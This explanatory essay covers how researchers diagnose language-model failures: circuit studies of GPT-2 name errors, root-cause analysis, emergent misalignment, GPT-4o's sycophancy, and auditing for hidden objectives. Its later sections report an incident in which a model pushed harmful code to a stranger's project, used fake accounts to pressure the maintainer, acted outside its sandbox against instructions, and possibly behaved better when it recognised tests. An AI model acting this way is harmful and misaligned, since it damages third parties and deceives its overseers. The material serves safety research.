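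With the extension, the circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers. Overall agreement therefore rose by only 31 prompts in 26,000, too little to notice in the average. The gain in error agreement held up under resample ablation, where it rose from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement rose from 91.4% to 97.7%. On a further 5,200 prompts, however, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the search was meant to allow.

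On this task, fewer than 2% of the possible additions were enough to recover most errors. This answers one objection to the test. If thousands of tiny contributions produced each error, no compact circuit could reproduce it, and an explanation could not be faulted for missing it. The 56 errors that were not recovered may still have been produced this way.

### From the object word to the wrong name

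In one of the errors, GPT-2 small completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with a preference for "Courtney" over the correct name, "Sara". In the original circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the second "Courtney" to lower the name movers' attention to that name. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the added heads bring in information from the object word, here "bone", which changes how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

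They tested this on the 137 newly reproduced errors. For each prompt, they took the signal that the S-inhibition heads carried from the giver's second mention in the extended circuit, and inserted it into the original circuit only along the path to the name movers' queries. This change alone made the original circuit give the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts, so the altered signal is sufficient for most of these errors, even without the added heads.

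Next, they kept the prompt unchanged but replaced what the added heads collected from the object word with what those heads would have collected from "snack". The extended circuit then gave the right name on 107 prompts. When they repeated the replacement while holding the S-inhibition heads' output at its earlier value, 68 of these corrections disappeared. So the object's influence passes through the S-inhibition heads in most cases, and by some other route in the remaining 39.

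In a second mechanism, five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the recipient's name, which alters the keys the name movers use to find it. The ordinary name movers then retrieve the right name less, while the negative name movers, which lower a name's score, retrieve it more. On another prompt, this makes the model answer "Vanessa" instead of the correct "Katie". Copying only the keys for the recipient's name into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, and copying the keys at any other position reproduced none.

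Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, at least 18 of the errors can arise by either route. Repairing one route might leave those errors in place, because the other could still produce them.

Wang and colleagues had shown that a wrong signal from the S-inhibition heads can reverse the answer, but not that natural errors arise this way. Zhang and colleagues link such a signal to at least 120 of 225 natural errors, though most of the evidence comes from experiments on reduced circuits. Substituting "snack" also doesn't show which property of the object matters, or whether the original word makes the model do worse or "snack" happens to help. Testers could learn more about the second point from behaviour alone, by replacing the word in the prompt with several others and running the full model.

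### Whether two studies found the same errors

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also found that the object word affects GPT-2 small's success on this task, with most of the failures on prompts about "the keys". The mechanism that Zhang and colleagues found may not explain this result, because the two studies scored errors differently. The audit counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, while Zhang and colleagues compared only the two names. At the error rate they found, 300 prompts would contain two or three errors, not 61.

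The prompts may not overlap either. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list the eight objects in a widely used version of the task, which include "bone" and "snack" but not "keys". If Zhang and colleagues used the same list, none of their errors involved "keys", the object that dominated the audit. In any case, only failures in which the model preferred the wrong name could have the mechanism Zhang and colleagues traced.

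The studies do agree that the object matters, although the rule of dropping the repeated name doesn't use it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the manual circuit differs most from the model on objects such as "kiss" and "necklace", and suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. In their worst cases, those components helped the model find the right name, whereas the heads that Zhang and colleagues restored led it to the wrong one. Information about the object probably affects the answer on many prompts and causes errors on a few.

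### Components whose removal corrects errors

Another way to look for the cause of an error is to search for components the model would do better without. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) define an error circuit as a small set of units whose suppression corrects failures while leaving right answers intact. They trained on–off switches for the MLP units of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, first on corrected solutions and then on the altered model's own attempts. On ten sets of similar maths problems, five per model, switching off fewer than 1% of the units raised accuracy from 0–36% to 76–95%. When they applied the same training starting from random sets of units, average accuracy stayed at or below 13.5% in all four cases they tried.

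Those accuracy figures include problems that the researchers used to train the switches. Rephrasing the problems without changing their structure gives a better test. On the rephrased problems, switching off the same units raised accuracy by an average of 46 points in Llama but only 15 in Qwen. Much of the effect in Qwen therefore depended on the wording.

Zhang and colleagues test whether a circuit is sufficient for an error by removing everything else and checking whether the error remains. Liu and colleagues test whether the suspected units are necessary for the error by removing them and checking whether it goes away. But training switches to produce right answers may also pick out units whose removal compensates for a fault elsewhere, much as strengthening components that were not faulty did in Rai and colleagues' study of parentheses. A researcher could check this by testing whether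 a circuit that includes the suspected units gives the same wrong answers as the model.

### Why reproducing an error is not enough to explain it

A circuit that outputs "Sara" where the model outputs "Courtney" cannot contain everything that produced "Courtney". A circuit must therefore reproduce an error to explain it, although whether it does so can depend on the choice of ablation. Defenders of the original name circuit can reasonably reply that Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small succeeds, so missing its errors does not refute their account. But a developer should not use such a circuit to diagnose failures without testing it on them.

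Passing the test does not rule out other explanations. The constant bias, for example, reproduced 46 of the 225 errors without explaining what caused them. The problem is worst when a circuit is tested on a single prompt. Wu and Barez look for a separate circuit behind each answer, and report that 1.3% of a model's connections can recover about 60% of its behaviour on a typical multiple-choice question. Searching answer by answer suits the study of errors, since each error may have its own cause. But *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) warns that a circuit's agreement with the model on one input is very limited evidence that they share an algorithm, because two quite different functions can give the same output for one input.

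Agreement on many prompts rules out some circuits but can leave more than one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits for a simple copying task in five Pythia models, found using prompts with words of different frequency. The circuits contained different connections, but the models seemed to process rare and common words in a similar way. Connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests were able to detect a difference, because they did so in small models that used separate components for two rules.

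The 63 added nodes may likewise be one of several sets that would reproduce the same errors. They are coarse, because each restores a head's whole output to every later component that receives it, including components that play no part in the error. In the copying task, keeping all of a component's outgoing connections instead of only the selected ones raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The manual circuit and its extension also keep every MLP layer active, so they can reproduce an error that began in an MLP without showing that it began there.

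Researchers can choose between circuits that make the same errors by finding changes to the prompt that make the circuits give different answers. If one circuit produces Courtney's name because of the word "bone" and another because of the way the model represents "Sara", replacing "bone" should correct the error only in the first. The full model's answer to the changed prompt would then be evidence against one of the circuits.

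## When has an explanation reached the root, and does it say what to change?

In some of its errors, GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name above the right one because the object word changes the signal from its S-inhibition heads. An investigator can then ask why the heads respond to that word, and why training produced heads that do. Every answer can be questioned in this way, so calling one of them the root cause requires a rule for stopping. The usual rule in engineering is to stop at a cause that someone can change to prevent the failure from recurring.

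### How engineers decide where to stop

*Root Cause Investigation Best Practices Guide* (Duphily, 2014) explains the rule for American space programmes, where some faults recurred on later flights because investigators had missed the root cause. The direct cause of a failure is whatever was immediately responsible for it, such as a bad solder joint, and the root cause lies further back. In one of the guide's examples, a company blames bad joints on an operator and reassigns that person. A few weeks later, inspectors reject another operator's work for the same reason. The root cause is that the company had not trained its staff properly.

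The simplest way to get from a direct cause to a root cause is the "five whys" technique, which comes from Toyota. The investigator asks why the failure happened, then why that cause was present, and repeats the question about five times. Duphily advises stopping when the answers are things nobody can act on, such as gravity. The investigator then reads the chain backwards, asking at each step whether fixing the cause would resolve the problem it is supposed to explain.

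A fault tree can show how causes combine, which a single chain of causes can't. The failure is at the top, connected to its causes by two kinds of gate. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must be present. Suppose a failure occurs if B is present, or if C and D are present together. Preventing it means removing B and also removing either C or D.

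Language models have both kinds of failure. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited a paper to Andrej Karpathy, an error that required both a familiar name and a missing fact, as under an AND gate. At least 18 of the wrong names GPT-2 small gave could arise by either of two routes, as under an OR gate.

Duphily also warns that a part may fail as a consequence of the real fault, for instance when something else overloads it. Likewise, an unusually active feature may be an effect of the real fault. A failure may also have "root" causes at several levels, depending on which actions the team considers feasible, so the root cause depends partly on who is investigating. A user can change only the prompt, a developer with access to the parameters can retrain the model, and the company that built it can also change the original training data.

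### Do complex systems have root causes?

Some critics think the term "root cause" does more harm than good. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook calls naming a root cause after an accident "fundamentally wrong". He argues that hospitals and power plants have so many defences that one fault is never enough for a catastrophe. Several small faults, all of them necessary, have to coincide.

Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, object that the name implies a single cause. They describe a hospital where a cataract patient received the wrong lens. Investigators blamed the presence of two lenses in the operating room and a failed double check, and the hospital responded with a new protocol, training and a poster. A year later, a different surgeon implanted the wrong lens in another patient. Peerally and colleagues add that investigators may stop at a cause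 convenient for everyone, leaving out problems the organisation can't or won't fix. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* reports that hospital investigations often stop at human error.

The five whys method attracts the most criticism. Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, gives the example of a patient who receives someone else's medicine. One chain of whys leads from an unchecked wristband to a broken wristband printer and its poor design. Another, equally reasonable, leads from two patients with similar names in one room to a shortage of nurses, a norovirus outbreak and a culture of rushing. A full tree for the same incident contains more than 75 causes on 30 pathways.

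Card also denies that the most distant cause is the best one to fix. A better printer would prevent only some of these errors, but a device that made it impossible to give medicine without checking the wristband would prevent them no matter why someone had skipped the check.

Official guidance has moved towards the critics' view. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) restricts the technique to simple problems, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024) tells investigators to look for all the causes, both organisational and individual.

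Cook's argument about coinciding faults challenges the idea of a *single* root cause more than the idea of root causes in general. If five faults were each necessary for an accident, removing any one of them would have prevented it. His stronger objection is that the mix of hidden faults in a complex system changes constantly, so the same accident was unlikely to happen again anyway, and a repair aimed at it adds little safety.

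That point applies less well to a language model. Its parameters stay fixed between updates, so the same fault can affect many users, and researchers can replay a failure with one thing changed, which no hospital can do. The point applies fully to the company that trains the model, because its data, methods and staff change from one release to the next. A useful claim about a root cause in a model therefore specifies the class of failures, the change that would prevent them and who could make it, and allows for other root causes.

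### Is the fault in the network at all?

A model's answer also depends on steps outside the neural network. A tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens, a decoding rule picks each new token from the scores, and the program adds that token to the text the network reads next. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) separates these steps so that researchers can test them one at a time. The scheme is based on the multi-tape Turing machine, a theoretical computer that keeps different information on different tapes. Boman's seven tapes hold the raw input, the tokens so far, the tokeniser's rules, the model's parameters, its activations, the scores and the token selected from them, and the text the user sees.

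For each stage j, the researcher changes something and measures the effect on errors:

Δⱼ = (error rate without the change) − (error rate with the change)

Boman calls the system sensitive to the change if Δⱼ is not zero, and suggests four kinds of change:

| Stage | Change | What a difference in errors suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | Split the same text into different tokens | The errors depend on how the input is represented |
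| Network | Patch or ablate an activation | The component affects the errors |
| Decoding | Keep the scores but change the rule for choosing | The fault may lie in selection rather than scoring |
| Fed-back text | Insert, remove or corrupt written reasoning | Later steps use what the model has written |

Letter counting shows why the tests are necessary. A natural explanation for a miscount is that the network receives tokens instead of letters. This may make the task harder to learn, but it doesn't make it impossible, because a network could in principle store the letter counts for every token in its vocabulary and add them up. If "strawberry" arrives as "straw" and "berry", the number of r's is 1 + 2 = 3. Researchers could compare the counts for different splits of the same word. They could also put a correct spelling into the text before the answer, then corrupt that spelling and see whether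 the count changes.

Boman stresses that a positive Δⱼ does not make stage j the only root cause. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model miscounts 40% of words. Splitting the words differently reduces this to 15%, and spelling them out reduces it to 5%. The two effects, 25 and 35 points, add up to more than 40 because both changes fix some of the same errors, so these figures can't be used to divide the blame between stages.

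Boman reports no experiments, so we don't yet know how much the scheme helps in practice. The decoding test would suit GPT-2 small's trouble with "the keys", since making the model choose only between the two names would distinguish cases where it prefers the wrong name from cases where it only prefers another continuation, such as "the".

### Tracing a failure to its training

When the fault does lie in the network, the next step is to find the training that caused it. Researchers have traced harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku to its later training, but not to any particular data. They have traced emergent misalignment further. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then varied the training to find the cause.

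They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. They also prepared secure and insecure answers to programming tasks. They then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and gave every copy 44 test prompts. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

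Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Since the correct and incorrect sets used the same questions, this is good evidence that the wrong answers were responsible.

Further experiments tested other explanations. A version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training became about as misaligned, which suggests that the bad data did more than undo that training. The model might instead have copied malice hidden in the wording of the wrong answers, which another model had written on instruction. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own answers and a grader rewarded the wrong ones. o3-mini also became misaligned, even though a reward carries far less information than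 a written answer. They take this as a sign that the model already had some representation of misaligned behaviour, which training strengthened.

The toxic persona feature fits that description. Wang and colleagues found it with an SAE they had trained on GPT-4o's original training text, before the harmful training. The feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. They propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from ordinary text. In their account, training on wrong answers strengthens whatever makes those answers more probable, including characters who would give them, so the model also adopts those characters' other behaviour. Some of o3-mini's written reasoning supports this account. After training that rewarded insecure code, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

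Harmful training also weakens some features. OpenAI later identified the feature whose activity fell most, an "assistant persona" feature that is most active at the marker opening each of the assistant's replies. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Subtracting such protective features from the original GPT-4o often did little to make it misbehave, so losing them seems to contribute to the failure without being enough to cause it.

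Finally, Wang and colleagues took the model that insecure code had misaligned and reversed the failure by training it on secure code. After about 120 examples, misalignment was down to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

### Which of these is the root?

Several of these candidates pass a causal test:

| Candidate | Test | Result |
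|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the later training | Train on correct answers instead | No misalignment |
| Stronger toxic persona feature | Subtract it from misaligned models | Less misalignment, in some models almost none |
| Weaker assistant feature | Add it back | Misalignment below 1% |
| Dubious characters in the original training text | Train a model without them | Not tried |

The wrong answers in the training data are the best candidate for the root cause if the aim is to prevent the next case. Replacing them prevented the misalignment altogether, and a developer can check data before using it. The share of wrong answers needed to produce misalignment varied by subject, from 25% for health advice to 75% for code.

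The features explain why training on bad car advice leads a model to suggest bank robbery, which the data alone does not explain. But neither feature is the whole mechanism. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting the toxic persona feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test, so a modest rise in its activity is not enough to cause misalignment.

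Adding the toxic persona to the original GPT-4o was enough to cause misalignment without any direct change to the assistant feature. This suggests that misalignment does not require changes to both features, even though correcting either one reduces the misbehaviour. Both changes could still be necessary if strong steering also cancels the assistant feature's effect in later layers. Researchers could test this by adding both features at once, at strengths that occur naturally in the misaligned models.

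In Duphily's engineering terms, a remedial action makes one failed unit work again, while a corrective action changes the process so that later units don't fail in the same way. Screening the training data is corrective, whereas retraining the misaligned copy is remedial, because another copy trained on the same bad data would also need retraining.

The recovery experiments also show that a repair can work without undoing the original cause. The copy retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. Health advice therefore repaired almost all of the failure if only malicious answers to general questions count, but part of the damage remained if insecure code counts too. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in an unrelated area mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehaviour, while training in the original area does more to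 reverse its cause.

### A diagnosis from outside the model

A few weeks before that study appeared, OpenAI investigated a failure in a released product, and its published explanation contains no analysis of the model's internals. In late April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI stopped the failure before it had a full explanation. Two days after completing the release, it changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation), and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

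OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a combination of causes. The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

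When OpenAI reviewed the update, it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the other results.

This closely resembles the accidents that Cook describes, in which several defences fail together. No method of examining GPT-4o's internals could have found some of the causes, such as OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy and its decision to overrule its testers. OpenAI's remedies included adding such a test and allowing problems with a model's behaviour to block a release. Like Card's device for checking wristbands, these measures could stop a sycophantic model from being released, whatever the cause of its sycophancy.

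The explanation of the training is weaker. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". Restoring the old version showed that something in the update was responsible, but not which part. To test the explanation, OpenAI could train versions with different changes left out. Three changes would give 2³ = 8 combinations, and the update had more. Comparing features before and after the update, as Wang and colleagues did, might have reduced the number of versions worth training. A release test makes it less urgent to find out which part was responsible, but a developer who wants to keep using thumbs-up ratings still needs to know.

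### Does finding the fault show where to repair it?

Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that knowing where a language model stores a fact is little help in deciding where to edit it. They located facts with a kind of activation patching, in which they corrupted the subject of a sentence and restored activations until the model gave the right answer again. They then changed the parameters of MLP layers to replace the fact with a new one. The layers patching identified were not reliably the best ones to edit, and edits to other layers could succeed.

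Defenders of localisation can reply that the two experiments test different things. Patching finds places where information about the fact is enough to restore the answer. An edit only has to introduce a signal strong enough to override that information, which it can do at many points on the way to the answer. On this view, patching may have found the right place, and the mistake was to assume that it must also be the best place to edit. Card makes the same point about wristbands, that the most effective place to intervene need not be where the problem began.

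If an edit overrides a fact without removing it, the old answer may return when a user rephrases the question or a developer trains the model further. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that most methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge seemed to have only hidden it. The location of a repair might therefore matter more for how long it lasts than for whether it works at first. To test this, researchers would need to compare two repairs that work equally well on the original prompts, one at the located fault and one elsewhere, and check whether each still works on reworded prompts and after further training.

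The emergent misalignment studies don't include that test, but they do allow a rough comparison between repairs guided by features and plain retraining:

| Repair | Misalignment afterwards | Side effects or remaining problems |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the toxic persona | Almost none after insecure code, more after bad legal advice | Researchers allowed up to 10% incoherent answers |
| Add the assistant persona | Below 1% in all models | Below 1% incoherent answers |
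| Retrain on secure code | 0.1% | Some other misbehaviour above its original level |
| Retrain on correct health advice | 0.5% | The same, and more insecure code than after retraining on secure code |

Retraining did at least as well as subtracting the toxic persona, without an SAE or any diagnosis. Adding the assistant feature came close to matching retraining. The comparison is uneven because the retraining results come from one misaligned model and the steering results from several. Steering also has to continue for as long as the model is in use, whereas retraining changes the parameters once. OpenAI says adding a single direction can feel like a "blunt instrument" next to the subtler changes that training makes. None of these experiments tried prompting. In the sycophancy case, OpenAI says new instructions quickly reduced much of the harm, but it still replaced the model.

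Repairs guided by a mechanism have had mixed results on other failures. Strengthening selected attention heads helped a lot with parentheses but much less with arithmetic.

Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad repair. Card describes what really happened at the Lincoln Memorial, a case often used to teach the five whys. Floodlights attracted swarms of midges that dirtied the walls, and the water used to clean them damaged the stone. Switching the lights on an hour later reduced the midges by about 85%, but tourists who had travelled hundreds of miles to take photographs complained every day, and the lights went back on. Developers face the same risk if they remove a model feature that also helps with tasks they forgot to test. Cook adds that repairs tend to make a system more complicated, which creates new ways for it to fail. For example, a later update could disturb a permanent steering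 direction.

The internal findings on emergent misalignment were more useful for choosing training data than for choosing which activations to change. If wrong answers in different subjects all strengthen the same persona, correct answers in one subject should repair damage from another. Correct health advice largely repaired the damage from insecure code. The toxic persona also responded to 5% bad data, so a developer could use it as a sign to check a dataset before tests show any misbehaviour.

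That warning was easier to find because Wang and colleagues already knew which failure they were looking for. They also tried ranking features without the misalignment prompts, using only the change in activity on the training data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. A developer who didn't know about the failure would have to recognise these features from their descriptions, and would have no known misbehaviour to use in testing whether they mattered.

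## Do investigators who can look inside a model do better than those who cannot?

Auditors of a new model usually don't know which failure they are looking for. In an auditing game, organisers train a flaw into a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. Because the organisers know the flaw and decide what each investigator can use, they can compare investigators who can see inside the model with those who can only question it.

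### Games with a known answer

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early game of this kind, run by researchers led by Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit the mistakes of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Synthetic documents in the training text described the supposed mistakes, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model also learned not to admit its objective when asked. All three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective, but a fourth team that could only send prompts did not.

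The auditing game supports giving auditors more access, but it can't show how much the internal tools contributed. Only one of the four teams failed, and it had the least access. If the teams were equally able and access made no difference, there was still a one-in-four chance that the team that failed would be that one. The successful teams could also search the training data as well as use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so they could have learned the objective from documents about flawed reward models without examining any activations.

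*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares the tools more directly. The researchers chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, and trained each into four versions of a model, for 56 models in all. None of the models disclosed its hidden behaviour when asked directly. The same AI agent then investigated the models with different tools. It did best with external tools that use another model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. Internal tools sometimes helped, but not as much.

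Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not make the agent more successful. An SAE might list a revealing feature among hundreds of irrelevant ones, and the agent still has to recognise it. The benchmark therefore measures what one agent can do with a tool, and a more skilled investigator might get more out of the same evidence. The agent found behaviours more easily when the model had learned them from synthetic documents than from demonstrations. Anthropic's 2025 model had learned its objective partly from synthetic documents, so it may have been an easy case.

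So far, good questioning has done better than internal tools at finding planted behaviours, but this may not hold for backdoors with unusual triggers.

### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

Internal evidence has been more useful for predicting whether an answer will be right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, on tasks ranging from manipulating symbols to recalling facts and following instructions. They compared internal signals that play a known causal role in the model's answer with ones chosen without regard to their role.

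Two methods use the causal signals. Counterfactual simulation intervenes on the model to check whether it has computed the variables that the mechanism requires. Value probing reads from the activations the values of those variables, such as the position of the right name in the name task, and uses them to predict whether the answer will be correct.

Both methods predicted correctness well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, they did better than methods based on signals without a known causal role. A correlate such as the word "keys" in the GPT-2 small audit helps only on prompts that contain it, while a variable that the model's answer depends on should stay relevant as long as the model solves the task in the same way.

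The result also helps explain why Google DeepMind's classifiers built on SAE features mostly failed to generalise to new data. Those features were interpretable, but nobody had selected them for their causal role. Selecting them that way requires someone to have already found the mechanism for the task, and nobody has done so for most of what people ask current models to do.

### Scoring the investigator

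Researchers increasingly use AI agents to search for mechanisms, so they need a way to tell whether an agent has investigated well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines a system built on Claude Opus 4.1. According to the AI Accelerator Institute, the agent forms hypotheses about a model's components, designs tests, and groups components that do the same job. On six well-known circuits, its explanations looked competitive with those of human experts.

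Some of that success may have come from memory. When prompted directly, Claude could recite details of the indirect object circuit, including layer numbers. It could often infer which circuit it was studying even when the researchers didn't name the task. An agent that recalls the published answer gets the same score as one that works it out, but only the second would help explain a failure that nobody has explained yet.

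The experts' answers were not fully reliable either. Some heads that experts had labelled "previous token" attended to the previous token only 42% of the time. In some cases where the agent disagreed with the published account, further analysis supported the agent, so scoring it against the experts' answers would have marked it wrong in those cases.

The paper proposes a test that needs no expert labels. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. The test's results mostly matched the experts' groupings, but it applies only to certain kinds of component. It checks only whether two components are interchangeable, not what either does, so an agent could pass it with the wrong explanation.

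An investigator model cannot identify a planted flaw from memory if the answer stays out of its training data. Researchers who plant a flaw know the correct answer about the behaviour, but not about the mechanism behind it. In a real incident, investigators have no known correct answer about either.

### An incident investigated twice

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) set several models a capture-the-flag exercise, a security puzzle in which the model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

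In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic later called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

Anyone can make that judgement from the record of what the model did, but the record is less clear about why it did so. Mythos 5's written reasoning referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. In August, AISI was still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The transcript fits two explanations. The model may have acted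 because it took the people for fictional characters, or it may have used the fiction as an excuse for something it would have done anyway.

### What replays and questions showed

The two explanations predict different outcomes if the model has better evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI without examining activations. During long tasks, a model's earlier work is periodically condensed into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and inserted up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the situation.

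With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

These results suggest that an honest mistake doesn't fully explain the attack, because correcting the mistake changed the model's answers but not its actions. An explicit prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 replays, so it could be controlled. But the replays started when the attack was already under way, so they tested whether better information would stop a plan the model had already adopted. That may be harder than preventing the model from adopting it.

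The gap between models' answers and their actions depends partly on what they are asked. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked after agreeing that it would. Just three showed a clear gap when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which it treats the evidence in a way that favours the conclusion that lets it continue the task.

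The one-sidedness suggests bias, but a model that answers "simulated" more often also has more occasions to give a bad argument for that answer, so the count doesn't separate bias from how often the model reaches that conclusion. Comparing only answers that reached the same conclusion would be fairer. The researchers acknowledge more broadly that both the written reasoning and the answers come from the model under investigation, and that it is unclear how to verify them.

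### Better training or better recognition of tests?

AISI next tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises to see whether the July behaviour was an isolated case. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among newer Anthropic models, the rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason for the improvement. Better training may have made the newer models respect limits, or they may have become better at recognising when someone is testing whether they will. Mythos 5 wrote about a possible alignment test in only 2% of these runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the lower rates to better alignment.

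When the newer Claude models held back, they mostly wrote that the action was harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. The newer models' reasons could reflect better values, but a model that suspected a test and knew what the testers wanted to see would give the same reasons.

Anthropic has some experimental evidence that training affects biased reasoning. Before releasing Mythos 5, it trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task, and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable. Later, Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training, using a wider range of these exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

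This experiment changes the training and keeps the starting point the same, so it is good evidence that the exercises improve scores. It doesn't show how they do so. Anthropic measured the outcome in simulated tests, and a model trained on many impossible tasks might have learned to recognise such tasks as tests. The training could then have improved scores at least partly by teaching the model to recognise when it was being tested.

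Anthropic's own simulations also give a less favourable picture of the newer models. In 150 runs of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are not directly comparable with AISI's, because Anthropic counted a wider range of actions and its automated tester tried to provoke them. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was fake, which was true. Simulations may therefore make these models look better behaved than they are if they suspect an alignment test, or worse if they recognise that the environment is simulated.

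An intervention inside the model could help show whether Mythos 5.1's low rate comes from better training or from recognising the test. Anthropic's researchers had already exposed hidden misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting a direction linked to recognising tests. If doing the same to Mythos 5.1 left its rate near 0.3%, and subtracting unrelated directions of equal strength also had no effect, the case for better training would be much stronger. If the rate rose sharply, and the unrelated directions did not cause a similar rise, that would be evidence that the model had been recognising the test.

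### What internal measurements added

Anthropic did examine activations in an earlier investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It covers four other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

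In July, Anthropic first said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have inferred the models' beliefs only from what they wrote. An automated monitor made a similar mistake. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results.

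The revised account draws on several kinds of evidence:

| Finding about Mythos 5 | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It could recognise signs of the real internet | Separate copies judged each tool result on its own | They judged 79% to be real; the original reasoning did so for 1% |
| Such signs changed its statements but not its actions | Replays with edited evidence, at one point in the run | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%; actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45% |
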